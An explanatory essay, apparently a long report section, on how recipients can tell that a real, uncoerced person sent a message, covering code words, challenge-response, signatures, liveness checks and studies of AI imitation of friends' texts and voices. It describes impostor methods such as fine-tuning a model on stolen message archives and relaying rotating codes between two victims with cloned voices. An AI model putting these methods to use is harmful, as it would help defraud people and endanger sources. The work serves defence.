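# Proving that a real, uncoerced human is behind a message

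## What a message can and cannot prove about its sender

People who get a message from someone they know rarely ask for proof of who sent it, relying instead on the account, the writing style and what the writer seems to know. AI has weakened all of this evidence, because a language model that has read a person's old messages can carry on a conversation as that person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as increasingly hard to tell from people online, in the text it produces, the faces and voices it generates for video chats and the way it operates websites. A recipient who wants to be sure that the sender is a real person, and that nobody is forcing them, now needs further evidence.

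The subject involves four roles. The correspondent is the person who is supposed to be behind the message. The recipient is the person or service that must decide whether to trust it. An impostor poses as the correspondent without the correspondent's help, either personally or by running an AI. A coercer forces the correspondent to send a message, reveal a secret or pass a check.

Hackers can use a stolen account to impersonate its owner even without AI. According to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026), the French deputy Éric Bothorel received a phishing link to a counterfeit page in autumn 2026, sent from an acquaintance's hacked account on the messaging app Signal. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev got a similar message from a German colleague he had not been in touch with for several years. He was suspicious partly because its English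 contained expressions typical of Russian, which a language model could easily have removed. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, found that attackers had written in a German journalist's name to about half a dozen others, using a discussion about who should negotiate for Europe over Ukraine as bait. Anyone who followed the steps would have added the attackers' device to their own account on Telegram, another messaging app, letting the attackers read and send messages there.

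### Four claims in one

"It was really her" can mean at least four things:

- Presence: a living human is at the device when the message goes out.
- Identity: that human is the correspondent.
- Authorship: the correspondent wrote this message, or read it and approved it.
- Freedom: the correspondent is acting without a coercer.

A security key, the small device that people plug into a computer to log in, can show that someone is present without showing who it is, because anyone can press its button. A comment in a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list archive, *Can we document protections (if any) around userHandle (with user-verification)?*, distinguishes "user presence", which means pressing a button on the key or clicking a secure dialog, from "user verification", in which the device collects a PIN or a biometric. The comment adds that some software skips the biometric when it is inconvenient,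 for example when a closed laptop lid covers the sensor, so a service should always check which of the two it received.

Proving a sender's identity doesn't prove that the sender wrote the message. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier imagined a rogue program that displays one message on the screen and signs another. Alice sits at her own computer, types her own passphrase and clicks "OK", but she has never seen the text that goes out under her name.

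A person who retypes an AI's text is present and has, in a sense, approved it, but did not compose it. A teacher marking an essay cares about who composed it, while an editor acting on a request mostly needs the sender's approval. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) examines programs that judge from typing rhythm whether a person composed a text. Rhythm perfectly separated human typing from no human typing, but it was far worse at showing whether the typist had thought up the words. Composed and copied typing lay about 1.28 standard deviations apart, so even the best possible cut-off errs at least 26% of the time. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) is more optimistic, and proposes comparing pauses with the complexity of the passage being typed, since composing a hard sentence takes thought.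 The first paper's negative result covers detectors that use timing alone, so it does not settle whether this combination would work.

A person can write a message without sending it freely. For example, a man might write to his bank with a coercer beside him. He chooses the words himself and reads them over before sending, but he would not have sent the message without the coercion.

The claims also don't build on one another in a fixed order. Someone who freely writes a message at noon and schedules it for midnight may be asleep when it goes out, so authorship and freedom can hold without presence.

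### A reporter abroad and her editor

A reporter is travelling abroad for a story. Her editor gets a message from her account, in her usual tone, asking for a confidential source's phone number. Five different situations could produce this same message.

1. An impostor has stolen her account and uses an AI that has read her old messages.
2. Her own AI assistant is answering for her, with her permission.
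3. She is at the keyboard, and a coercer is forcing her to write.
4. A coercer forces her to pass a check once, and an AI then continues the conversation.
5. She has willingly lent or sold her means of proof, such as her phone, her password or a credential, to someone else.

| Situation | Is a human present? | Is it the reporter? | Did she write or approve this message? | Is she acting freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
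| 1. Stolen account and AI | Not necessarily | No | No | Does not arise |
| 2. Her own AI assistant | No | No | Only in general terms, beforehand | Yes |
| 3. Forced to write | Yes | Yes | She typed it, perhaps from dictation | No |
| 4. One forced check, then AI | Perhaps only at the check | Only at the check | No | No |
| 5. Proof lent or sold | Perhaps someone else | No | Not necessarily | Yes, in handing over the proof |

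The theft in situation 1 is common. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that one phishing campaign had given intruders access to thousands of accounts, with journalists among the targets. Some victims lost their accounts. In other cases the intruders linked their own device, so the real reporter might keep using her account while someone else also wrote from it. By June the same intruders were also seeking backup recovery keys, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). Such a key opens the account's old messages, which an AI would need to imitate the reporter. She can generate a new key for future backups, but that doesn't protect a backup the intruders have already downloaded.

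Situations 1 and 5 may look identical to the editor, but the reporter's motives differ. A reporter whose account was stolen will want to report it and help shut the impostor out, whereas one who sold access has a motive to keep the arrangement going. In situation 2 no outsider deceives anyone, but "I'm fine, please send it" from an assistant is no evidence of how the reporter is at that moment.

### The basic tools

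A shared secret is information that only the sender and the recipient are supposed to know. Suppose a reporter and her editor agree on the number 5318 before she leaves. If the editor asks for it and she types it into the chat, she has shown that she knows it. But anyone who reads the chat then knows it too and can send it again tomorrow, which is called a replay attack.

Challenge-response prevents an impostor from reusing a recorded reply by changing the question every time. The editor sends a new number, say 2406, and the reporter adds it to their shared secret, 5318, and answers 7724. The next day the editor sends 1150 and the right answer is 6468, so yesterday's reply no longer works. Addition is too weak for real use, since an eavesdropper who saw 2406 and 7724 could subtract one from the other to find the secret. In the version described in the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards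 institute, the reporter's device puts the challenge *c* and the secret *s* through a hash function *H*, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to run backwards, and returns *H*(*c*, *s*). The editor's device does the same calculation and compares the results. The secret also has to be much longer than four digits, or an eavesdropper could try every possible secret until one produced the recorded reply.

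NIST distinguishes a challenge that never repeats from one that nobody can predict. The difference matters because an impostor who can guess tomorrow's challenge may be able to trick the reporter into answering it today. Neither property stops an impostor who forwards the editor's question to the real reporter and passes her answer back, or a coercer who stands next to her while she replies.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer's computer combines the message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the result against the message. If the reporter signs "Hold the story until Friday", nobody can change Friday to Monday without the check failing. But a signature by itself doesn't protect against replay, so anyone can send the same signed sentence again the following week and it will pass.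 Schneier wrote of his own signed documents, "I am not signing anything; my computer is." He explained that a signature proves that the private key was in a computer when that computer made the calculation.

A secure chip, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, is a protected part of a phone or computer that creates a private key and never releases it. A thief who copies every file from the reporter's phone to a laptop still cannot sign as her from the laptop. Malicious software on the phone is harder to stop, because it may be able to send the chip a message to sign. Schneier raised this objection in 2000, arguing that the chip depends on the untrusted computer around it for all its input and output.

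Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, try to close part of that gap. In the system they built at the company Aerendir Mobile, the phone computes a hash of a file, then reads its motion sensors for one second to look for the tiny movements of a living hand. The chip signs only after this check, and every signature needs a new one. They point out that other systems typically test for a live person only at login and let later actions through, which is the weakness exploited in situation 4. They claim only that a valid tag is evidence that a human was there. It does not show who that was, whether they read the file or whether a human wrote it. The design also assumes that no attacker can tamper with the software that runs the motion check, so it does not answer Schneier's objection.

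Checks like this one also make mistakes. They can let through an impostor (or, in a pure test of presence, a machine), which is called false acceptance, or turn away a genuine person, which is called false rejection. For the motion check, Gharib and colleagues cite a false acceptance rate of 0.00015 over 61,000 attempts on Android phones, or about nine errors, and none in 40,000 on iPhones. A low false acceptance rate isn't enough to show that a check is accurate, since one that rejected everybody would score zero. If the editor asks three questions about shared memories and requires three right answers, fewer impostors will pass, but the check will also reject more genuine reporters who are tired and have forgotten a detail such as the name of a restaurant.

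When impostors are rare, most of the people who fail a check may be genuine. Suppose, hypothetically, that one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, and that a check lets through 1% of impostors and turns away 5% of genuine reporters. In 100,000 checks, 99 impostors and 4,995 genuine reporters would fail, so only about 2% of failures would be impostors. An editor who treated every failure as an attack would nearly always be wrong, and might cut off a reporter who needs help.

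### What encryption and an unchanged key show

End-to-end encryption protects a message on its path between devices by scrambling it on the sending device so that only the receiving devices can read it. In *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, an internet standards body's design for encrypted messaging, Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues write that the basic unit is "not the user but rather the 'client'". A client is a name and a set of public keys, and its owner proves ownership by knowing the matching secrets. One person can have several clients, such as one on a phone and another on a laptop, and an app may show messages from all of them identically. The editor may therefore be unable to see which device a message came from, even though the cryptography distinguishes them.

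Signal lets two people compare a safety number, a code for their chat that changes when the underlying keys change. If the reporter and her editor compared numbers in the office and the number is the same tonight, that is good evidence that nobody has substituted other keys to intercept their messages, but a coercer may still be holding her phone. Signal's *What is a safety number?* states that the number does not verify anyone's identity, although the same page tells users that matching numbers mean they are communicating with the right person. That is true only while the right person is using the device, which is presumably one reason for the advice to compare codes face to face. The app's newer automatic check confirms that both sides are using the correct keys, but *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that it does not prevent impersonation or account compromise.

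Signal notes that switching phones or reinstalling the app does not always change the safety number, so an unchanged number is not firm evidence of an unchanged phone. In some messaging systems, as Beurdouche and colleagues mention, all of a user's clients must share one signature key pair, so an intruder who links a device signs with the same key as the victim. Neither problem requires breaking the encryption, which stayed intact in the takeovers that the FBI and CISA described.

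### Six views on restoring the assurance

Proposals for giving the recipient something better to go on fall into six groups, which differ in the claims they address.

- People who know the correspondent well should rely on recognising her style, her voice and the memories they share.
- Correspondent and recipient should agree on a secret in advance, such as a code word, and use it when a message seems doubtful.
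- The recipient should run a liveness check, a test of whether a face, voice or touch comes from a living person present at that moment.
- Trusted institutions should issue personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person without revealing which one.
- The correspondent should have a duress code, a prearranged signal that looks normal to a coercer and tells the recipient that someone is forcing her.
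- Designers should build systems in which a forced act does not count, for instance by letting people hand a coercer a fake credential whose acts the system silently discards.

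## Recognising a person by style, voice and shared memories

Recognition needs no equipment or preparation. An editor who has exchanged messages with a reporter for ten years knows how she spells, what she jokes about and which stories they worked on together. Friends leave much of what they know about each other unwritten, so someone who steals an account cannot download it.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for relying on this knowledge. The researchers used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of that person, all based on a small language model. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years then saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the imitations' answers, and ranked them all by how likely each was to be genuine. The friends put the real answer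 first more often than any imitation's. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, did not, and they ranked one imitation's answers significantly above the real ones.

A similar argument applies to voices. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) report in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that the brain represents the voices of people we know more distinctly than other voices. A clone that fools strangers may therefore be less convincing to a partner or close friend, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests.

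However, the friends in the ranking experiment had an advantage, because the real answer was always among the options. An editor who gets a single message has nothing to compare it with.

### Chatting with an imitation of a friend

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder situation. Twelve people supplied their message histories, which the researchers used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it to produce the reply the person had really sent, given the conversation up to that point. The computing cost less than $5.

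Some versions also had a memory. A language model condensed old conversations into notes on particular events, combined related notes, and summarised the results as broad themes, such as several years of quiz competitions. During a chat, the system chose the relevant themes and retrieved the detailed notes under them.

The researchers then recruited 114 people who knew one of the twelve and who chatted for three minutes at a time without knowing whether their partner was the real person or a model. They mistook the best model for the real person in 44% of their chats with it, and accepted the real person as genuine in only 71% of chats with that person.

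With error rates this high, a chat that seems genuine is weak evidence. If a recipient starts out thinking she is equally likely to be talking to her friend or the model, and the chat then seems genuine to her, the probability that it is her friend rises only to 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.444), or about 61%. The participants also knew that some partners might be machines, which people reading ordinary messages rarely consider.

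Style mattered more than memory in these results. Commercial models given only instructions, a sample chat and the memory system tended to sound too polished and enthusiastic, and the best of them passed in 25% of chats. The small model matched that after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Adding the memory to the best fine-tuned model raised its pass rate only from 42% to 44%, well within the margin of error. The memory helped on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, where the average rating for seeming human rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On general topics the rating fell slightly, and the researchers noticed that models sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

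Texting someone often helped more than being close to them. Siblings and good friends who rarely texted each other had trouble telling the person from the model. An editor who usually phones a reporter may therefore know her very well and still judge her messages poorly.

Questions about the present exposed the models most reliably. Participants asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was and what was happening there. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. The models all dated from 2024 and had no access to live information, but an impostor can now use an AI that searches the web. A question about the reporter's surroundings is still useful if the editor can check the answer independently. A question about a shared memory is riskier, because the answer may be in the stolen messages.

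### When the impostor is a friend too

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, put the real person and the impostor into the same chat, a setup they call the Personal Imitation Game. To find out how well humans do, they recruited ten groups of three students who knew each other well. In each round, one student was the interrogator, one was the target, and the third pretended to be the target. The three spent up to ten minutes discussing a set problem, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The interrogator then had to say which of the other two was the target.

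Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Those who were wrong gave an average confidence of 72%, compared with 86% for those who were right.

In interviews afterwards, the students described three kinds of cue: writing habits, personality and biographical facts. Most groups relied on word choice, on details such as typos and emojis, and on signs that someone was diligent or outgoing. They rarely mentioned how fast a person replied.

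Closeness had no clear effect. Of the three closest groups, one got every round wrong and the other two got every round right. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that close friends recognise each other more easily but are also better at imitating each other, although ten groups are too few to test this. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, so the game mostly measured how well people recognise style and personality and provides little evidence about shared memories.

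The researchers then built an AI to play as the paper's lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and added them to the instructions for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material.

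Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues played against an AI imitating him, without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds the AI competed with a human friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the AI in seven. In 20 rounds it competed with the author himself, and interrogators correctly chose him in 13. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI imitates him better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell the AI from him. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

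The AI tended to overdo the author's habits. One friend noticed the same greeting three times, and another saw a favourite phrase appear too early in the conversation. A third insulted it and was surprised to get no retort. Shared memory also helped at least once, despite the rules, when a friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The AI was given the same exchange and missed the clue. Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a newer model might make fewer of these mistakes.

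### Software that compares writing styles

Careful analysis can catch an impostor who has fooled friends and relatives. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 while they were travelling around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists showed that the two used them for different grammatical purposes.

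Authorship verification makes this kind of comparison with software. An analyst supplies some texts that the person certainly wrote, along with the text in question. Many methods first hide the topic words, so that two texts don't look similar merely because both are about football. Some then count short sequences of characters, or model how the writer uses grammatical words such as "of" and "which". Others use a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, with texts by the same author ending up close together. In each case the result is a similarity score, which Zeng and Nini convert into a log-likelihood ratio:

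LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ]

A positive value is evidence that the same person wrote both texts, and a negative value is evidence against it. A value near zero is inconclusive.

Zeng and Nini gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets, and asked it to rewrite other texts in each person's style. They then tested the imitations with six authorship verification methods. The methods mostly rejected them, although one often gave values near zero. Long, elaborate instructions to GPT-4o worked no better than a single sentence. The imitations were rejected partly because people repeat themselves, while GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating.

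This is compatible with the results of Shi and colleagues, because Zeng and Nini tested software instead of human readers and did not test fine-tuned models, which were the most convincing in *IMPersona*. A more determined impostor may do better against software too. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, cite an earlier attack on verification software that succeeded in up to 78% of attempts.

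Gupta and Ishihara compared six newer models, using product reviews by 100 Amazon customers. Each model read three reviews by the same customer and wrote a new one, about 700 words long, on a different kind of product. By the study's threshold, 32.5% of the reviews from Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed as the customer's own work, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the other five models.

Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Under the simpler instructions, the researchers counted 743 exact matches between its sentences and those in the reviews it had read, but only 58 when they compared each customer's own reviews with one another. Such copying is easy to detect in a long review but would probably be much harder to notice in a chat, where people send "on my way" repeatedly, so an AI could reuse the reporter's real sentences without arousing suspicion.

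Short messages are generally hard to verify because they contain few of the habits that the software looks for. Suppose the reporter uses "whilst" once in every 200 words and other people use it once in every 2,000. In a 500-word text, she has about a 92% chance of using it at least once, compared with 22% for someone else, so its absence would be a strong hint that she was not the writer. In a seven-word message, even she has only about a 3% chance of using it, so its absence is almost no evidence that someone else wrote the message.

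Real verification combines many such habits, but it still needs a lot of text. For each Twitter author, Zeng and Nini used 2,000 words and punctuation marks of known writing and 500 of questioned writing. Messages in the students' rounds of the Personal Imitation Game averaged seven words, so 500 words would take about 70 messages. An editor who receives one line asking for a source's phone number cannot wait for that many.

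### Cloned voices

If a message seems odd, the editor can phone the reporter, but AI can also copy voices. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. When listeners heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they said about 80% of the time that both were the same person. Listeners rarely confused two real people with similar voices. Other listeners judged whether a single clip was real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

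In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game to see how this ability is changing over time. Players listen to a clip and decide whether it is real or fake. Both researchers work at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, and Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,768 |
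| Systems that produced the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine voices correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

People were almost as good at spotting fakes as before, but they mistook about 36% of genuine recordings for fakes, up from 27%. Detection also varied widely between systems. Participants caught only 61% of the clips from commercial services, which are among the easiest for an impostor to use. Some of the change may come from the test itself, because the recordings were different in 2026 and the participants were volunteers who found the game online.

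Distrust of real voices matters as much as belief in fake ones. If the reporter manages to call her editor from a borrowed phone and he hangs up because he thinks her voice is a clone, she may not get another chance to ask for help. Widespread distrust also makes a phone call less useful for settling doubts about a written message. Müller and Choong recommend that campaigns to raise awareness of fakes also warn against excessive suspicion.

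These experiments used voices that listeners generally did not know personally, and the evidence on familiar voices is mixed. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 Spanish listeners judged 76.7% of clips correctly when they knew a celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which familiarity raised accuracy from about 50% to 80%.

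Familiarity may even mislead people. In CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, Hope McVean of Lancaster University reports preliminary results from 120 listeners. They identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump as fake, compared with about 73% for a less famous speaker. One listener decided that a speaker must really be Trump because they thought the speaker was an idiot.

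Celebrities are a poor substitute for friends, however, because most people have never talked with them. A professor is somewhat closer to the case of the editor and the reporter. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) tested participants on a voice clone of a professor they knew, and they judged the clone correctly only 37% of the time. That is discouraging, but students may not know a lecturer's voice nearly as well as a friend's. Most listening tests also use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, whereas an editor on the phone can ask questions and hear how the caller reacts.

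### What recognition can still do

Recognition is most useful as a warning, as it was for Christo Grozev when a colleague's English sounded Russian. People may also notice more than they can explain. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, but they still rated the sound of real and synthetic speech differently.

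An editor who feels that something is wrong should therefore take the feeling seriously. But because people so often reject genuine friends, the editor should run a stronger check rather than break off contact. The editor should also run that check when a message sounds exactly like the reporter but asks for something dangerous, such as a source's phone number. A familiar style is not enough to justify sending it, because style is easy to imitate.

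Even perfect recognition would not show whether a person is being coerced. If someone forces the reporter to write to or phone her editor, her phrasing, memories and voice will all be genuine. The editor could identify her correctly and still put the source in danger.

The editor may notice signs of pressure. Messages a coercer dictates may not sound like the reporter, and fear may change her voice. But a coercer can let her choose her own words, and a tired person on a bad line may also sound strained. None of the experiments described here tested whether friends can tell forced messages from free ones. The reporter could try to raise the alarm by writing oddly, but unless she and her editor have agreed on what that means, the editor may take her for an impostor and stop replying.

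## Code words and other secrets agreed in advance

An AI can imitate a reporter's writing and voice because there are plenty of examples of both. But if her editor asks for a word that the two of them chose in person and never wrote down, the AI has no record to find it in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, therefore recommends a family password, which it describes as a decades-old answer to a modern problem.

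Hany Farid, who co-wrote the voice-clone experiment with Barrington and Cooper, takes the same view. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, he calls the idea simple and "nontrivial to subvert", provided people remember to ask for the word under stress. He and his wife have a code word. A secret word or phrase is also the first tip in the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), and the American Bankers Association Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025) gives the same advice.

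A code word costs nothing and works over any phone or app. No company or government has to take part, so no outsider learns who is checking whom. However, the two people need a safe way to share the secret beforehand, so the method is of little use between strangers.

### A fixed word

Advisers disagree about what makes a good code word. The EFF wants one that people can remember in a panic, and suggests an inside joke or a name well known in the family. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* warns against pet names and birthdays, and accepts inside jokes only if no outsider could work them out. The stricter advice is safer against an impostor who has stolen years of messages. An AI could search those messages for running jokes and might narrow the options to ten, giving the impostor a one in ten chance on the first guess. Picking a word at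 random from a list of 2,000 would reduce that chance to one in 2,000.

The word should also be unlikely to come up by accident. A *Scientific American* editor and her partner had trouble agreeing on one because, for each suggestion, he imagined hostage-takers using the word without knowing its significance.

A code word shared by a whole group shows only that the speaker belongs to the group, and any member can give it away. Another of the magazine's editors proposed a question that only her family could answer, and a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises using a different word for each group and changing a word if anyone posts even a hint about it online.

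The main weakness of a code word is that using it reveals it to the listener. Suppose a reporter and her editor have agreed on "marzipan". On Monday an impostor phones the reporter in a clone of the editor's voice, says he has to make sure it is really her, and asks for the word. She tells him. On Tuesday he phones the editor in a clone of the reporter's voice and says "marzipan". The editor now trusts the impostor more than he would have without a code word.

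Giving each person a separate word does not fully solve this, because someone has to speak first. If the editor does, an impostor posing as the reporter learns the editor's word and can use it to get the reporter's. A sensible rule is that whoever asks for something sensitive gives the word, but never to someone who has phoned them. If they use a word on a doubtful call, they should replace it afterward.

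Farid recommends that couples ask each other for the code word now and then, because people easily forget a password they rarely use. They should do this face to face, because an impostor could otherwise get the word by pretending to practice.

### A question about a shared memory

People who have not agreed on a secret in advance can ask about something they both remember. The best-known example is an attempted fraud at the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024, which Lepido (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but were sent from an unfamiliar number. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction.

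The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier (Alberto Felice De Toni's *Decalogue of Complexity*), and the call ended abruptly.

Lepido saw the WhatsApp messages, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* agrees with that account on the main points but may not be independent of it. The executive was already suspicious of the number and the voice before asking the question, so the question wasn't the company's only protection.

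It was a good question because it was recent and hard to guess, but it would have failed if Vigna had recommended the book in a message that the impostor had stolen. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends asking unusual questions, and adding another if the first is guessable, according to the news site ForkLog. An impostor with a one in 20 chance on each of two unrelated questions has a one in 400 chance of getting both right, though the calculation doesn't hold if both answers are in the same stolen archive. But a reporter who remembers each answer 90% of the time will get both right only 81% of the time, and the EFF warns that people in a panic forget even basic facts.

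### Calling back on a known number

The editor can also hang up and phone the reporter on a number already in the editor's contacts. An impostor can fake the number on the editor's screen, but that does not redirect the editor's new call to the impostor. The National Cybersecurity Alliance therefore advises people to call back on a stored number, even if the caller begs them to stay on the line.

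Contacting the supposed victim works well when that person is safe and reachable. Scammers once phoned Jennifer DeStefano with an imitation of her 15-year-old daughter's voice and demanded a ransom. The scam failed when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. The FBI (2025) advises families to always try to contact the supposed victim before considering a ransom payment.

An unanswered call back to a reporter's usual number is harder to interpret, because she may be in trouble and using a borrowed phone after hers was stolen or confiscated. If someone does answer, it could be a thief using a voice clone. Calling back shows only that someone can answer that number now, so it works best together with a code word.

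### A code that keeps changing

An authenticator app, which many people use to log in to bank or email accounts, can turn a fixed secret into a changing one. Two phones store the same key, and each combines it with the current time to display a six-digit code, typically a new one every 30 seconds. Someone who overhears a code cannot use it after it expires.

An editor at *Scientific American* set this up with his brother. Whoever is suspicious asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads out the first three digits, then the one who asked reads out the last three, so each proves that he has the key. An impostor who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance at either step. Casa, which sells secure bitcoin storage, has built a similar two-way check with six-digit codes for calls between its customers and advisers.

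However, an impostor can get around the code by phoning both people at once. When the editor asks for the first three digits, the impostor asks the reporter for them in the editor's voice and repeats her answer to the editor. The editor then reads out the last three, which the impostor passes on to the reporter. Both are now convinced that they are talking to each other, even though the impostor never had the key. He has to do this before the code changes, but that may be feasible with two phones and two voice clones.

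### Challenge-response inside a phone call

Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, built a version of cryptographic challenge-response that works over ordinary phone calls and needs no internet connection. The caller and the recipient must first share a secret key *K* by some other route, for example when a customer registers with a bank. The phones then exchange data by making tiny changes to the sound of the speech, which listeners hardly notice:

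1. The caller's phone sends a short fixed signal to start the check. If none arrives in time, the recipient's phone treats the call as unauthenticated.
2. The recipient's phone sends a challenge, made up of a fresh random 64-bit number *N* and a 64-bit session number *S*.
3. The caller's phone puts *K*, *N* and *S* through a keyed hash function and returns the first 128 bits of the result.
4. The recipient's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a signal to confirm.

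Someone without the key has a negligible chance, one in 2<sup>128</sup>, of guessing the answer. Hearing one answer doesn't help with the next. If an impostor tricked the reporter's phone into answering a challenge on Monday, he would learn only the answer to Monday's number. On Tuesday the editor's phone would choose another of about 18 quintillion numbers, and Monday's answer would be useless. If he had tricked the reporter into revealing "marzipan" instead, he could have passed every check until the reporter and editor changed the word.

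The difficult part is getting the data through a phone line. The system hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, and at the default strength the receiving phone misreads about 8% of bits even on clean audio. Rabhi and colleagues expand each 128-bit message to 511 bits so that the phone can repair up to 55 errors. Clean audio would typically produce about 41. When a filter cuts out high and low frequencies for a fifth of the signal, the average rises to about 52, close to the limit. Each 511-bit message takes just over 20 seconds to send, so the whole check lasts about a minute.

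| Audio | Passed on the first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.4% | Over 99% |
| High and low frequencies filtered out for a fifth of the signal | 62.2% | 95.0% |

The phones strengthen the hidden signal after each failure. Including repeats, the check took 63 seconds on average, and the slowest run took 106. Rabhi and colleagues report no false acceptances of impostors without the key, as the mathematics predicts. Under the harshest filtering, the check would still reject about one genuine caller in 20 after three attempts. The tests used recorded conversations and a simulated phone line, so performance on real networks may differ.

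CallShield identifies only the caller's device, by checking that it holds the key. It does not check whose voice is on the line. Rabhi and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot hijack a call in progress or control the phone network. That assumption matters because the answer depends only on *K*, *N* and *S*, so it is not tied to a particular line.

### Ruling out an interceptor

*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011) specifies a method for encrypted internet calls that lets two people who share no key beforehand check whether someone is intercepting their conversation. The two phones first exchange public values and use them to calculate a common key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. An interceptor can defeat this by setting up a separate key with each caller, then relaying the conversation while listening to it.

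To reveal an interceptor, each phone calculates a short authentication string from its key and shows it as a few characters or a pair of words. The callers read their strings aloud. The strings match if nobody is between them. If someone is, each caller's phone has a different key, so the strings will almost certainly differ.

A 16-bit string has only 65,536 possible values. Without further protection, an interceptor could see both sides' public values and then prepare 256 candidate keys for each. That makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, so he could expect to find about one pair whose strings match. ZRTP prevents this with a commitment, in which the phone that starts the exchange sends a hash of its public value first and the value itself later. The interceptor must therefore choose his own values before he sees both of theirs, which leaves him a one in 65,536 chance of escaping notice.

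The phones also store a secret from each call and mix it into the keys for the next one. An interceptor who misses one call can therefore never rejoin unnoticed, and a successful comparison on one call helps protect later ones.

That protection depends on correct software. Tests in *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) found a flaw that allowed wiretapping even when callers compared the strings correctly. SPIES Lab's *Crypto Phones Security and Usability* reports that people also miss mismatches.

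Voice cloning is a deeper problem because the string is not secret, so the comparison is only as reliable as the caller's ability to recognise the voice reading it. Zimmermann warned that relying on a robot voice at the far end is "worse than useless", because an interceptor can easily forge one. An interceptor can now clone the editor's voice and have it read out whatever string the reporter's phone displays. The one in 65,536 figure does not cover this attack. The callers can avoid it by comparing the strings in person.

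### Comparing two secrets without saying them

Off-the-Record is an encryption system for chat programs. Alexander and Goldberg (2007), in *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging*, added a way for two people to check whether they know the same secret without revealing it. They wanted to let people use shared memories safely, because someone who simply answers "Where did we first meet?" gives the answer away if an interceptor asked the question.

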